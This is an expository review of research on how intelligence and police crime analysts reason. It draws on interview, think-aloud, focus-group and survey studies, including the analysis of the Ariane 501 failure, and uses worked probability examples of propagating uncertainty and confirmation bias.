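The observation that analysts jump back and forth is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the labels. People also usually remember a case as tidier than it was, so if seven analysts still described reasoning that seemed haphazard, their original reasoning was probably at least as haphazard.

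### Anchors and the doubt they carry

Klein and his colleagues had used "anchor" for the key data around which people build an understanding. Wong and Kodagoda widened the term to include suppositions, even hunches, that analysts make where the data are missing or ambiguous.

One analyst interviewed for Groenewald and colleagues' paper had a phone found in the pocket of a dead man, a known offender. Nobody had made calls from it since his death. The analyst therefore treated the phone as the dead man's "at this point in time" and could start to trace the people he had called. To strengthen this attribution, the analyst checked which mast the phone used most in the mornings and evenings and compared its location with the man's address.

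The second check is much better than the first. The calls would also have stopped if the man had been carrying someone else's phone, so the fact that they stopped hardly helps to show whose phone it was. A borrowed phone would be less likely to have been near his home at night, unless he had borrowed it from someone he lived with.

In a 2016 paper, which Groenewald quotes at length, Wong and Kodagoda describe three things that analysts do with such material:

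- **Anchoring** gives the analyst a first understanding of the situation, from which reasoning can start. The analyst can correct it later.
- **Laddering** extends the story from an anchor by connecting it with other data and further assumptions. Expert analysts seemed able to keep several of these "ladders" in mind at once.
- **Associative questioning** means asking about things that may have no known connection with the case, such as who else was in the area or what else happened that night.

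Associative questions are the most useful of the three for finding missing hypotheses, because asking what else happened that night may suggest a different story, while laddering extends an existing one.

An analyst may forget that an anchor was provisional. To use invented numbers, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the phone belonged to the dead man. If it did, there is a 90 per cent chance that a certain associate was with him on the night he died. If it did not, assume the associate was not there. The chance that the associate was with him is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 per cent. An analyst who now takes it as certain that the phone was the dead man's will report 90 per cent. Groenewald and colleagues describe the same problem when they say that uncertainty can "propagate from one conclusion to another". They advise testing the final conclusion for weak sources and for places where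 one inference rests on another.

Two findings that seem to support each other may share an anchor, which makes it more likely that both are false. Suppose the call records also suggest that a second person supplied the weapon, again with a 90 per cent chance if the phone was the dead man's and none if it was not. Each finding has a 28 per cent chance of being false. An analyst who treats them as separate will put the chance that both are false at 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 per cent. But both are false whenever the phone belonged to someone else. If the two findings are otherwise independent, the true chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 21 per cent.

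Police software can make this worse. The analyst with the dead man's phone also described merging a phone number with a person after "two or three confirmations". After the merge, a colleague who searches for the person will see the calls as that person's, and may not realise that the link was inferred. But keeping records apart makes patterns harder to see, and another analyst had trouble with an offender whose information was split over several files. The best solution is to link the records and keep the reason for the link visible.

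"Anchoring" is also the older name in psychology for a bias in which people start from a first estimate and do not adjust it enough when they learn more. Heuer thought that analysts do this too. An analyst may begin usefully from an anchor, as Wong and Kodagoda describe, and then fail to adjust it enough in the same case. Interviews about solved cases are a poor way to study this failure, because the anchor in those cases usually turned out to be good enough.

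### Hunches and templates

Analysts sometimes have too little information to form even a reasonable anchor. Gerber, Wong and Kodagoda (2016) examined how analysts get started in that situation. According to Groenewald's summary of their account, *intuition* makes an analyst concentrate on a piece of information without knowing why. A *leap of faith* is the analyst's interpretation, based on experience, of what that feeling might be about. *Insight* is a new pattern that appears unexpectedly when the analyst has to change the leap of faith or finds something that contradicts it.

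For example, an analyst may keep returning to one burglary in a series and decide that a different gang committed it. The analyst then learns from the records that the usual gang was responsible, but that its regular driver was in custody that day. The guess was wrong, but it led the analyst to discover the driver's absence.

A leap of faith resembles abduction because both go from something odd to an explanation of it. But in Peirce's account, the inquirer can state the surprising fact as a premise. An analyst acting on intuition may not be able to say what was surprising, so testing the leap is even more important because colleagues have nothing else to check.

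These interviews also provide little evidence of how far to trust a hunch. Police analysts may get more of the feedback that reliable intuition requires than military analysts do, because a confession or a trial sometimes settles what happened. But someone describing a memorable solved case will naturally mention the hunch that solved it, and judging how reliable hunches are would also require counting the ones that led nowhere.

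Analysts also draw ready-made structures from experience. Selvaraj, Attfield and colleagues (2016) interviewed four police crime analysts for *How Analysts Think*, each for four and a half hours. They found that the analysts organised their work around "think-steps", which are templates that divide a case into elements. The analysts used think-steps to store and arrange data, decide what information to request, focus their research, simulate the case and shape the final report. They could also extend the templates as they worked.

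A template for a kidnapping, for instance, might have fields for the choice of victim, the vehicle, the hiding place and the ransom demand. It would be based on generalizations from earlier kidnappings, which is induction. If the vehicle field is empty, the analyst can reason that the kidnappers must have moved the victim somehow and ask for traffic-camera records. The template helps less if the crime is not a kidnapping, because an analyst who is filling in the fields may take a long time to consider that the "victim" arranged the disappearance.

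### Eleven kinds of problem

Groenewald and colleagues studied the problems analysts face and the strategies they use to deal with them. One researcher read transcripts from five experienced analysts in Britain and Belgium, marked every problem and strategy, and regrouped them until the groups stopped changing. This produced eleven kinds of problem, and the table gives one example of each.

| Problem | Example from the interviews | What the analyst did |
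|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Only a car and a name that might be an anagram | Asked officers to look for the name in the neighbourhood |
| Scepticism | Doubts about the analyst's own findings | Asked a colleague to look for anything different |
| Suspiciousness | A crime map with a hotspot at a shopping centre | Questioned whether the hotspot meant anything |
| Complexity | A new case with many police reports | Sorted what was known, probable and unknown |
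| Obscurity | Too much data | Compared someone's visits to a place day by day |
| Disparity | Crimes with no known connection | Looked for links that would make them a series |
| Mental block | No idea how to continue | Went to see the area |
| Exhausted options | The usual solutions did not fit | Looked farther away, along main roads, in case the offenders had cars |
| Gaps | Too little data to identify smash-and-grab thieves | Asked officers to search people nearby for tools that could break a window |
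| Data errors | One offender's information split over several files | Checked and corrected the records |
| Misconception | Behaviour that did not fit the analyst's idea of the crime | Asked detectives for more information |

Some of these strategies are good tests. A shopping centre will have more thefts than a quiet street because more people go there, so a hotspot there is likely whether or not a particular gang is at work. By questioning the hotspot, the analyst avoided treating it as diagnostic evidence.

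Other checks could strengthen a mistake. One analyst asked officers to look specifically at certain offenders, although there was "nothing concrete" against them. If the officers watch only those people, anything they find will be about those people, and they won't identify a thief who isn't on the list. Confirmation bias can enter a case this way even though everyone is collecting new evidence. Similarly, asking a colleague works as a check if the colleague looks at the material before hearing the answer, but otherwise it may do little more than reassure the analyst.

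The same analyst said that previous convictions "can't count at all", then added that they did count "in terms of my thought process", though not in the analysis. Few people could keep their thought process and their analysis separate just by trying. It also isn't clear that analysts should ignore convictions, because an offender's record can justify a higher starting probability. The mistake is to count the record twice, once in choosing whom to investigate and again as evidence that the choice was right.

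Another analyst was assessing whether a suspect had taken part in a crime. A phone had contacted the suspect's spouse after the crime and then not been used again, and the mast it used covered the suspect's whole region. Groenewald and colleagues count this as making the suspect's involvement more plausible. It does so only if guilty people are more likely than innocent ones to call home and then stop using their phones, which many innocent people do every night.

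The paper also explains why analysts choose one strategy over another, but this explanation relies more on the researchers' inferences than on the interviews. They reversed each problem to find the analyst's "aspiration", so that uncertainty became a wish for certainty. They then inferred the questions that analysts "may have had" in mind. These guesses are reasonable, but testing them would require asking analysts about them or watching analysts choose.

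The three papers on anchoring, intuition and the eleven problems also confirm one another less than they seem to, because different members of the group analysed the same transcripts, from eleven interviews with five analysts. If those five were unusual, all three papers would be wrong in the same way.

### Writing the argument down

Groenewald's thesis combines these ideas in a "sensemaking triangle" made up of three nested triangles. The innermost consists of deduction, induction and abduction, the middle one of anchoring, laddering and associative questioning, and the outermost of intuition, leaps of faith and insight. Which inference analysts mainly use depends on their experience and knowledge, and on how certain, ambiguous and plentiful the information is. As they learn more, they gradually move from a loose story they have little commitment to, to a formal argument that could survive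 questioning in court.

The triangle fairly summarizes what the analysts described, but it would be difficult to refute because it allows the inferences in any order and does not predict which one an analyst will use next. It also places critical thinking mainly at the later, formal end, which is late for checking an anchor because much of the argument may already depend on it.

Groenewald's thesis draws on interviews with nine experienced analysts from West Midlands Police and from Belgium's local and federal police. The first of its three studies used a semi-structured interview to find out how analysts keep track of their reasoning. The other two used the Critical Decision Method to examine how analysts become confident in a conclusion and how they use lines of enquiry to manage what is relevant. Groenewald used the results to build a framework in which analysts record each task, their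 justification for it and its outcome, and then join these records into a map of the argument.

The map can show two kinds of support. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only together, so if one fails, the support fails. In a convergent argument, each premise supports the conclusion by itself. The distinction is useful in the case of the dead man's phone, where both findings depend on who owned the phone. This is obvious once the analyst draws the findings, but before that they look convergent.

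Eight analysts from the same forces tried the framework on a simulated robbery case that used real anonymised crime data. They worked with a simple mock-up of the software, then rated it on a questionnaire. Groenewald found that their ratings were significantly better than the neutral score of 3. The analysts felt that the framework helped them formulate their reasoning and understand how confident they were at each stage.

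The ratings are encouraging for a first prototype, because analysts will not use a tool they dislike. But the ratings measure only what eight people thought of the framework, and no second group worked on the same robbery without it. An analyst may also feel more certain after drawing a neat map of a wrong argument. A stronger test would add a second group and compare both groups' conclusions with what happened.

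### American analysts with novel problems

For the study behind *In Pursuit of Insight* (2022), Adrian Wolfberg interviewed 36 American intelligence analysts who had solved problems that were new to them, to learn how insight comes about. A short paper from National Intelligence University (2022), a US government institution, gives examples of insight, including a new view that challenges an old one and the discovery of someone's hidden motives.

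Wolfberg found that insight emerged from a complicated interaction between internal tension and "priming", in which an earlier experience prepared the analyst for the new idea. Both involved emotion as well as thought, and other people as well as the individual. According to Recovering Fed's *In Search of Insight* (2022), a blog post about the research, every analyst drew on past experiences unrelated to the problem. One had lived abroad and learned that two countries can share a language and still have very different cultures.

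This partly fits the London group's findings, since Gerber and colleagues also thought that insight arrives unexpectedly and that experience prepares analysts for it. But they meant experience of similar cases, whereas Wolfberg's analysts drew on parts of their lives unrelated to the problem. The difference may come from the work, because a police analyst has seen many burglaries, while an analyst facing a new kind of problem has no earlier cases to consult. For abduction, this suggests that good hypotheses can come from almost anywhere, and that an office whose analysts all have the same background may think of fewer good ones.

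Wolfberg concluded that nobody can predict or control when insight will emerge. That may well be true, but interviews with people who succeeded cannot establish it. To find out whether tension predicts insight, a researcher would also need to study analysts who felt the same tension and never solved the problem. The role of past experiences needs the same comparison, because someone who has just solved a hard problem can usually recall an experience that seems to have helped, and analysts who failed might have had just as many relevant memories.

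A larger sample would not solve this, because Wolfberg chose people who had solved novel problems and the London group asked about memorable cases. These choices also rule out using either study to estimate what share of analysts draw on unrelated experience. If Wolfberg had instead picked the 36 at random from all analysts, and all 36 had drawn on such experience, he could be 95 per cent confident that at least 92 per cent of analysts do so. With seven analysts, the figure would be only 65 per cent.

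These interviews are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. A single detailed account can show that an analyst sometimes builds on a supposition before testing it, or that an idea can come from an unrelated memory. Software designers can use such findings, for example by letting analysts move between explaining and testing in any order and by marking suppositions clearly. The interviews help trainers much less, because trainers need to know which habits lead to correct conclusions, and analysts who reached wrong conclusions may have had the same habits.

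## What analysts do when they are observed and think aloud

Interviews about past cases depend on memory, and the interviewer often cannot check whether the analyst's conclusion was right. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving analysts a question whose answer is known and watching them work on it. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers record and analyse their words.

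Watching analysts work can show habits they leave out when describing it. Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, first interviewed analysts, who said they judged the quality of information by its source. When analysts had to choose between actual documents, they also considered whether a document was a translation, an abstract or a second-hand account, and whether its author had written it too soon after the event.

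### Recording and coding the talk

Patterson and colleagues asked each analyst to think aloud and to read out the number of every document they opened. Two investigators watched, and sometimes prompted an analyst who fell silent. They made audio and video recordings and saved the analyst's searches, search results and notes. The researchers needed these records to know which document was on the screen when an analyst made a remark such as "That's a good one!"

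The investigators then turned the records into timelines of each analyst's searches, reading, statements and handling of contradictions. For the reading timeline, one investigator wrote a draft and the other checked it against the video. They settled disagreements by looking for more evidence and debating it. Two coders also compared each analyst's final briefing with a list of 20 points about the case, marking each point as accurate, vague, inaccurate or missing. They gave the same mark 84 per cent of the time. Coders assigning marks at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed about 39 per cent of the time.

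Coding speech as deduction, induction or abduction would be harder, because people seldom state all their premises. Suppose an analyst reads that a piece of a rocket broke off and says, "so it was mechanical." The analyst may be proposing a mechanical fault to explain the breakage, which is abduction, or deducing one from an unspoken and false rule that rockets break up only when a part fails. Patterson and colleagues did not code for the three forms, so any match between their observations and Peirce's scheme is an interpretation.

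Talking can also change the reasoning. It takes some attention away from reading, and explaining a choice interferes more with the reasoning than voicing a thought does. The researchers sometimes asked analysts why they considered a document good, and a person who has to defend a choice may examine it more carefully than usual. If an analyst says nothing about an important sentence, the researchers also cannot tell whether the analyst skipped it, misunderstood it or found it too obvious to mention.

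### Searching for the cause of a rocket failure

The analysts in this study had to explain the loss of Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket's guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4 and could not handle the number of digits in Ariane 5's horizontal velocity. The main and backup guidance units shut down almost together and sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's computer treated as flight data. The engine nozzles swivelled, and the rocket veered off course, began to break up and automatically destroyed itself.

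The researchers chose this accident because its cause was unusual. Most launch failures are mechanical, so an analyst who relied on the usual pattern would get the cause wrong. They asked each analyst for a short briefing on when the accident happened, why it happened and what its immediate effects were. Each session lasted three to four hours.

Ten professional analysts took part, one from each major division of an American intelligence agency. Their managers had picked them as among the best in their divisions, and they had 7 to 30 years of experience. Some knew about satellites or launch vehicles, but none knew enough about the accident to give the briefing without research. Patterson and colleagues analysed only eight of the sessions. Of the other two analysts, one researched the wrong satellite failure. The other could not finish because the printer was broken and he normally printed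 documents to compare them side by side.

The database held about 2,000 published documents. About 60 per cent were directly relevant, 35 per cent gave background and 5 per cent were irrelevant, including articles about women named Ariane. The researchers identified nine "high profit" documents, which gave detailed accounts from credible sources. They were the official inquiry report of 19 July 1996 and eight later articles.

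All eight analysts searched by keyword and then stayed with a set of results that seemed small enough to browse. Most reached that set by narrowing an earlier search, and nobody widened one. One analyst's first search returned 725 documents, so he limited it to those dated after 1 June 1996 and worked from the remaining 419. Each analyst opened between 4 and 29 documents, chosen by title and date, and relied mainly on one to four of them.

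| Analyst | Minutes spent | Documents in final search | Documents opened | Errors in spoken briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 161 | 29 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 68 | 169 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 28 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 44 | 29 | 4 | 1 |

Every analyst missed some of the nine best documents, though not always because of a poor search. Analyst 8's search returned eight of the nine, but he opened twelve other documents instead. The titles were little help in choosing what to read. "Europe: Causes of Ariane 5 Failure" was an inaccurate translated account, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the nine.

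Some searches also skewed towards older articles. Analysts 3, 6 and 9 used "1996" as a search term, presumably to find the right accident. Only 14 to 27 per cent of their results dated from after 1996, compared with 33 to 44 per cent for the four other analysts whose results the researchers checked. These three analysts were therefore drawing on an unrepresentative sample, with fewer of the later articles, which often contained corrections.

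Analyst 7 already knew that the accident involved guidance software, so he searched for "software" and "guidance". The search returned only 66 documents, including seven of the nine best, but it worked because he was right. If a fuel leak had destroyed the rocket, the same search would have left out many of the documents that could have shown he was wrong. Confirmation bias can affect an inquiry in this way before the analyst has read anything.

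Some analysts, while thinking aloud, considered searching again for specific information but did not. By then they knew their list of results well and had marked and sorted it. Several were uneasy about not knowing what else the database contained. Patterson and colleagues compare this with a study by Blair and Maron, in which legal researchers believed they had found about 75 per cent of the relevant documents but had found only about 20 per cent.

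### Persistence and errors

Patterson and colleagues compared the four analysts who had relied on at least one of the nine best documents with the four who had not. The first group spent 78 minutes on average and opened 22 documents, compared with 32 minutes and seven documents for the second. The first group made no errors in their spoken briefings and the second made six, although the two groups covered about the same number of points.

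The two groups had almost the same average experience and did not differ significantly in what they knew about the accident beforehand. The researchers concluded that analysts found the best documents mainly through persistence, which is plausible. But everyone in the first group spent longer and opened more documents than anyone in the second, so the study cannot show whether good documents or extra time prevented the errors.

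The difference in errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three people made all six errors, and all three would fall in the second group by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Analyst 7, who was in the first group, also made an error in a written briefing. If he is counted, at least three of the four people with errors would fall in the second group by chance about 24 per cent of the time. The researchers call their statistics suggestive and say they did not design the study to confirm such differences.

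Analyst 8 avoided errors without using any of the nine documents. He said he had worded his assessment as what others had "reported". This makes a false statement less likely, because it can be true that the French reported something even if the report is wrong. But the client still has to decide whether to believe the report.

### How analyst 9 reached a false cause

Analyst 9 had 18 years of experience but knew nothing specific about the accident. He searched for "1996", "European Space Agency" and "satellite", which returned 250 documents. He added "lost", which cut the list to 42, and "rocket", which cut it to 29. The final list contained none of the nine best documents.

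He first opened an article about a 1994 Ariane failure. After sorting the list by date, he glanced at a November 1997 article about the second Ariane 5 flight. It mentioned that a software failure had caused the first rocket to veer off course, but he said nothing about this. He then carefully read an article from 5 June 1996, the day after the accident. According to this article, the nozzles had swivelled abnormally after 37 seconds and broken off, which triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

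The article was accurate but did not give the cause of the rocket's failure, which nobody yet knew. Analyst 9 supplied one, first saying that the rocket had lost guidance, then noticing that the nozzles had broken off and concluding, "so it was mechanical." In his briefing, he blamed a problem in the steering and propulsion system.

His first guess was a reasonable abduction, because past launch failures gave him inductive grounds to expect a mechanical fault, and such a fault would explain the swiveling nozzles. He went wrong at inference to the best explanation, because he accepted his hypothesis without comparing it with any rival. Bad guidance data would also make nozzles swivel, so this was not diagnostic evidence. He also left out the deductive step. If a mechanical fault had destroyed the rocket, later articles should have named the faulty part, and he could have looked for such an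 article.

Some invented numbers show how much the sentence he passed over could have changed his estimate. Suppose that nine in ten launch failures are mechanical and one in ten is due to software. Suppose also that a journalist writing 17 months later is 50 times as likely to blame software when software was the cause as when it was not. Noticing the sentence should then have raised the probability of a software failure from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent. Analyst 9 could have kept his general belief about rockets and still reached the right answer if he had noticed the evidence that this rocket was an exception.

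Patterson and colleagues classify the error as relying on an assumption that did not apply. They think he probably missed the contradiction because he was focused on the second flight when he read about the first. If he never read the sentence, the error began with a lapse of attention, before he made any inference. The recording doesn't show whether he read it, because he was silent at that moment.

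The analyst rated his confidence at 3 out of 5 because he had not checked the information against an independent source. The investigators then asked him to show how he would become more confident. He read more articles, including one explaining that the software came from a slower rocket, and said, "now my analysis has changed." He corrected himself only after the investigators asked him to continue, so if they had only listened, the study would have recorded his wrong answer as final.

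Even during this check, he nearly counted the same evidence twice. He opened the November 1997 article for the third time and called it a confirmation, then wondered whether he had seen it before. Analysts had described this problem to the researchers in interviews as "creeping validity".

### Contradictions and old news

Analysts 6 and 7 read two of the same documents and reached different conclusions about why the rocket had swerved. A translated article from 5 July 1996 wrongly stated that the guidance units had reset themselves in flight and taken the rocket's position at that moment as their reference point. A later article in a trade magazine correctly explained that the computer had mistaken diagnostic data for flight data.

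Analyst 6 read the translated article first and adopted its explanation. By the second article, this analyst was asking why testing had not revealed the fault, and did not comment on the contradiction. Analyst 7 noticed that the two accounts were incompatible. He found it hard to believe that a rocket would fly without any guidance input, which counted against the true account, and he thought the false one "sounds good". Despite these technical doubts, he preferred the true account because it was later, came from a better source and was not a translation. He still used the word "reset" in his briefing.

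Checking sources against each other does not help if all of them are out of date. The rocket had been carrying four scientific satellites called Cluster. Analyst 6 read an article from June 1996 in which a scientist called the mission "dead, dead, dead", and another from July that seemed to agree. The two sources were independent and credible, and their reports were reasonable at the time. But in April 1997 the project announced that it would rebuild all four satellites. Analyst 6 never opened an article with this news and told the investigators the project was over.

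A source can also present a revised date as the original one. Analyst 4 wanted to know how long the accident had delayed the next launch, so they looked up the original date and the actual one, October 1997. An article stated that the launch had been "initially set for May", which suggested a delay of five months. But May was already a revised date, as the launch had been due around September 1996 before the accident. Analyst 4 had made a valid deduction from a false premise. In the briefing, analyst 4 mentioned a delay but didn't say how long it was.

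These errors were hard for the analysts to detect. Analyst 6 made more errors than anyone else but was "very confident" because "everybody agrees". The analysts who explained their confidence cited the quality of their sources, how far those sources agreed, or how thoroughly they had worked. None mentioned looking for later corrections. Before using agreement as evidence, an analyst should therefore check that the reports have different dates as well as different authors.

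### Judging other people's explanations

Patterson and colleagues expected to see abduction, which they define as inference to the best explanation. They found little sign of it in the usual form, in which a person collects facts, lists hypotheses that would explain them and picks the best. Instead, the analysts broke documents into topics, compared what different authors had written about each topic and put together an account they could defend.

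The researchers' explanation is that journalists and investigators had already done the first round of abduction, so the analysts mostly had to decide whose explanation to believe. To do so, they considered why the accounts might differ. An author might have written too early, misunderstood the engineering or had a commercial reason to exaggerate the damage.

These are also hypotheses that explain an observation, but the observation is what someone wrote, not what happened to the rocket. So the study shows analysts using abduction more on reports than on events, but it does not show that they rarely use it. Tecuci and colleagues also distinguish between an event and a source's report of it.

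The task probably encouraged this. When the researchers ran the study, the official inquiry had already published the cause, so a diligent analyst could find the right hypothesis without inventing it. An analyst trying to learn why a brigade left its barracks tonight has no such report. The study is therefore good evidence about how analysts search and choose among published accounts, but much weaker evidence about how they think of explanations nobody has written down.

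The rocket investigators had a harder abductive problem. A software failure explained why both guidance units shut down almost together, but not the unexpected twisting force during the ascent, which had a separate mechanical cause. An investigator who treated the software and mechanical explanations as rivals and chose one would have left some of the evidence unexplained.

### How analysts judge someone else's rigour

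A supervisor usually sees an analyst's finished report but not the searches behind it. In *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007) studied how professionals decide whether such a report is good enough to send to a policy maker. They asked nine intelligence analysts, with a median of 20 years of experience, to criticise other people's work instead of doing an analysis themselves. This suited participants who were busy and whose own work was secret.

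Each participant read two short reports, supposedly by junior analysts, on the obstacles to using liquefied natural gas to meet American energy needs. The researchers had designed one to represent a rigorous process and the other a shallow one. The participant compared the reports aloud, judged which process was more rigorous and decided whether either report was ready to send. The researchers then provided documents showing how each analyst had supposedly worked, and asked for the same judgements again.

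Participants also ranked these documents by their usefulness for judging rigour, with 1 as the most useful. The rankings show which criteria mattered most to them.

| What the document showed | Rigorous process | Shallow process | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the analyst relied on most | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Hypotheses considered | 5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Consultations with other people | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
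| Research notes | Kept | None | 4.1 |
| Documents read | 26 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Search topics | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Folders used for storage | 7 | 4 | 6.6 |

Participants cared most about the main sources and the hypotheses, and least about how the analyst had filed the documents. Zelik and colleagues conclude that participants were more interested in why an analyst had done something than in how. One participant wanted a timeline showing how the hypotheses had changed during the work.

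Five of the nine changed their minds about which process was more rigorous after seeing how the analysts had worked. Some of those five claimed that the documents had only confirmed their opinion. Three switched to the process that the researchers had designed to be rigorous and two switched away from it, so the number who chose it rose only from six to seven.

The same fact could count for or against an analyst. Some participants saw consulting colleagues as a sign of thoroughness, while others saw it as a sign that the analyst did not know the subject. Readers also could not tell from a finished report why an obstacle was missing. One participant pointed out that the analyst might have investigated it and found it unimportant, which would be rigorous, or might simply have failed to do the research.

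This is a problem of abduction because the supervisor observes a gap in the report and has to explain it. Asking to see the analyst's hypotheses is a good test because only an analyst who considered the obstacle should have a record of rejecting it. Zelik and colleagues did not code the participants' reasoning by type of inference. They also left participants alone to read, so the recordings contain the participants' stated reasons but not what they thought while reading.

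Appearance affected some judgements. The shallow report included a graph of gas prices that did not answer the question. One participant thought that charts made the report look a little more rigorous, while another dismissed the graph as "gratuitous". The pilot participant came to accept that the other process was more rigorous but still preferred the shallow report, which he thought suited a policy maker better. That preference is defensible if he was judging the writing, but a policy maker could not tell from the report that its author had opened only seven documents.

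Zelik and colleagues suggest that some participants may have stuck to their first judgement because of fixation, which means keeping a hypothesis despite evidence against it. They also list difficulties that Trent, Patterson and Woods identified in a separate paper on intelligence analysis, including fixation, environmental pressure and mistaking experience for expertise. The Ariane study gives some reason to take the last of these seriously, because years of experience did not distinguish the analysts who found the best documents from the rest.

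Before seeing how the analysts had worked, three participants thought that one of the reports was ready for a policy maker. Afterwards only the pilot participant did, and he chose the shallow one. Zelik and colleagues concluded that rigour is better understood as doing enough analysis for the purpose than as following a standard procedure. A few hours' work may be enough for an informal briefing to a supervisor but not for a decision about war.

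This definition is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to tell what is sufficient. The researchers decided in advance which process was rigorous, and neither report could be checked against an outcome. The study therefore shows which signs of rigor professionals look for, but not whether those signs predict correct conclusions. The Ariane researchers could check accuracy, but they watched too few people to establish which habits improve it.

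Most participants said they would prefer to question the analyst directly. Questioning would help explain a missing obstacle, but the analyst would be answering from memory and might not know what they had overlooked. Analyst 9 could have honestly told a supervisor that he had seen nothing about a software failure, even though he had opened an article that mentioned one.

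## What focus groups and surveys of analysts show

Observing each analyst for several hours is slow, so researchers also use focus groups and questionnaires to hear from more of them. In a focus group, a moderator leads a few people in discussing a set topic, and researchers study what they say to one another. Colleagues in these discussions use the vocabulary of their trade, correct each other and complain about the same obstacles. If one of them says that good analysts welcome criticism and nobody objects, the researchers have learned something about the group's norms.

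A focus group doesn't show whether the participants welcome criticism or how well they reason. Participants may also be reluctant to admit to shortcuts, especially in front of a manager. Because people respond to what others have just said, agreement among six participants is weaker evidence than the same answer from six people interviewed separately.

### Four focus groups in Ottawa

In 2008, researchers from Canada's defence research agency interviewed seven managers of intelligence analysts about the difficulties of the work. The managers came from only two organisations, one in the defence department and one in the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Adams, Thomson and colleagues held four focus groups in Ottawa in August and September 2011 to hear from more of the intelligence community, and reported them in *Capability Challenges in the Human Domain for Intelligence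 Analysis* (2012). The 23 participants came from eight organisations, including the federal police, the border agency and the security service. Nine were managers, six were analysts, four were trainers and four had other roles.

Each session lasted four hours. The first two groups, with 13 people, brainstormed about problems at every level from the individual analyst to the whole community. The researchers sorted the results into 29 topics under ten headings, and the other two groups rated and discussed that list.

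Participants discussed reasoning mainly as something to look for in recruits. They listed critical thinking among the skills an analyst needs, along with open-mindedness and attention to detail, and some suggested testing applicants for it. They had mixed feelings about expertise, which they thought could lead to tunnel vision and disregard for other people's views. They also said that people with advanced degrees sometimes overcomplicate problems and can be more rigid in response to alternatives or criticism of their work.

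Participants argued that analysts develop the real skills of the job by doing it. But they said that clients seldom give feedback on reports, and reliable intuition depends on feedback. Without it, analysts may spend years in the job learning which reports a manager will approve, but little about which of their conclusions were right.

The groups called time pressure the "tyranny of production". Organisations often judge analysts by how many assessments they complete, and participants said that tight deadlines might keep analysts from using the more sophisticated tools. Judging analysts by output gives them a reason to stop at the first satisfactory explanation, because looking for evidence against it may not add to their count. An individual analyst can do little about this. An expert panel summarised in Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)*, a draft from the University of Melbourne,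 likewise concluded that the whole management structure has to support rigorous analysis.

Participants wanted a standard list of training courses for everyone in the community. They strongly supported mentoring, but noted that the best mentors often have the least time for it and that their organisations do not reward it. They also wanted researchers to compare the methods that official doctrine prescribes with the ones analysts actually use, and to find out whether those methods work.

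The 13 people in the first two groups also answered written questions. On average, they thought their own organisations were about a quarter of the way to having adequate analytic standards. They considered an analyst's process and the outcome about equally important in judging intelligence work, but five of the 13 said they had not thought about the distinction before. That is surprisingly many for people in this profession, since an analyst can reason well and still be wrong, and a manager who overlooks the difference may reward a lucky guess.

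The ratings of the 29 topics were less informative. Participants rated how valuable research on each topic would be, from 1 to 5, and every average fell between 3.1 and 4.5. Adams and colleagues had hoped to use these figures to set priorities but concluded that they could not. Better coordination and information sharing among agencies had the highest average and also took up much of the discussion. Poor sharing can keep an analyst from thinking of the right hypothesis.

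Adams and colleagues found many of the same concerns that the seven managers had raised, such as the need to identify an analyst's essential skills and to evaluate existing techniques. The focus groups covered more organisations than the interviews and included analysts and trainers, but the two studies were only partly independent. Two of the researchers worked on both, and they recruited participants partly through their own professional contacts. The last two groups also began with a list based on the first two, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept other topics from emerging.

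### Discussions of a reasoning aid and of teaching

Few group discussions seem to have dealt directly with how analysts reason. *Validation Workshop of the DRDC Concept Map Knowledge Model* (Gauthier, 2010) describes one of the closest examples, a half-day workshop in February 2010. Participants from several Canadian government organisations tried out concept maps, which show ideas in boxes joined by labelled lines. Three groups each drew a map of "analytic integrity" and discussed how such maps might help analysts.

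The workshop participants thought that a map could help an analyst organise ideas and find gaps in an argument. They also found mapping difficult and slow to learn, probably unsuited to quick tactical problems, and perhaps useful mainly to people who think visually. The research group that developed the map on display ran the workshop, so participants had a reason to be polite, which makes their criticism more credible. The workshop did not test whether people who draw maps reach better conclusions. The participants' comments suggest that analysts with the least time would be the least likely to use a map, although they may be the most likely to overlook a gap.

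Canada's Department of National Defence also used focus groups and surveys for its *Evaluation of Defence Intelligence* (2020). The evaluators found that some candidates for military intelligence posts lacked the desired skills. The department also concluded that instructors at the military intelligence school needed more training in how to teach, even though students and senior managers rated them very highly. A test is needed to show whether a course changed how students reason, since high ratings may show only that they valued it.

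### How 144 analysts ordered their work

The Canadian participants had asked for a comparison of prescribed and actual methods. Two British surveys come close to providing one, although they rely on what analysts say they would do. For the earlier survey, Dhami and Careless (2015, *Ordinal Structure of the Generic Analytic Workflow*) divided an analyst's work into six stages. They based the stages on literature about analysts' workflows and intended them to fit any type of intelligence analysis. The table applies the stages to the brigade that left its barracks at night.

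| Stage | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture requirements | Finds out what the client needs to know and why | Asks what the commander will decide on the basis of the answer |
| Plan analytic response | Compares possible methods and sets priorities | Decides to look first for evidence that would separate an attack from flood relief |
| Obtain data | Selects relevant data from the best sources | Requests photographs of the column |
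| Process data | Organises, reformats or charts the data | Plots the column's route on a map |
| Interpret outputs | Tests alternative explanations and judges how confident to be | Considers which hypothesis best explains the route |
| Communicate conclusions | Presents the answer and separates fact from inference | Reports the likeliest purpose and the remaining doubt |

Dhami and Careless gave 144 UK intelligence analysts a short scenario and six activities, one from each stage, and asked them to put the activities in the order they would usually do them. Only 16 per cent put all six in the logical order. Another 14 per cent got just the first or second half in order. Analysts tended to skip planning or leave it until late, and to interpret results before they had processed the data.

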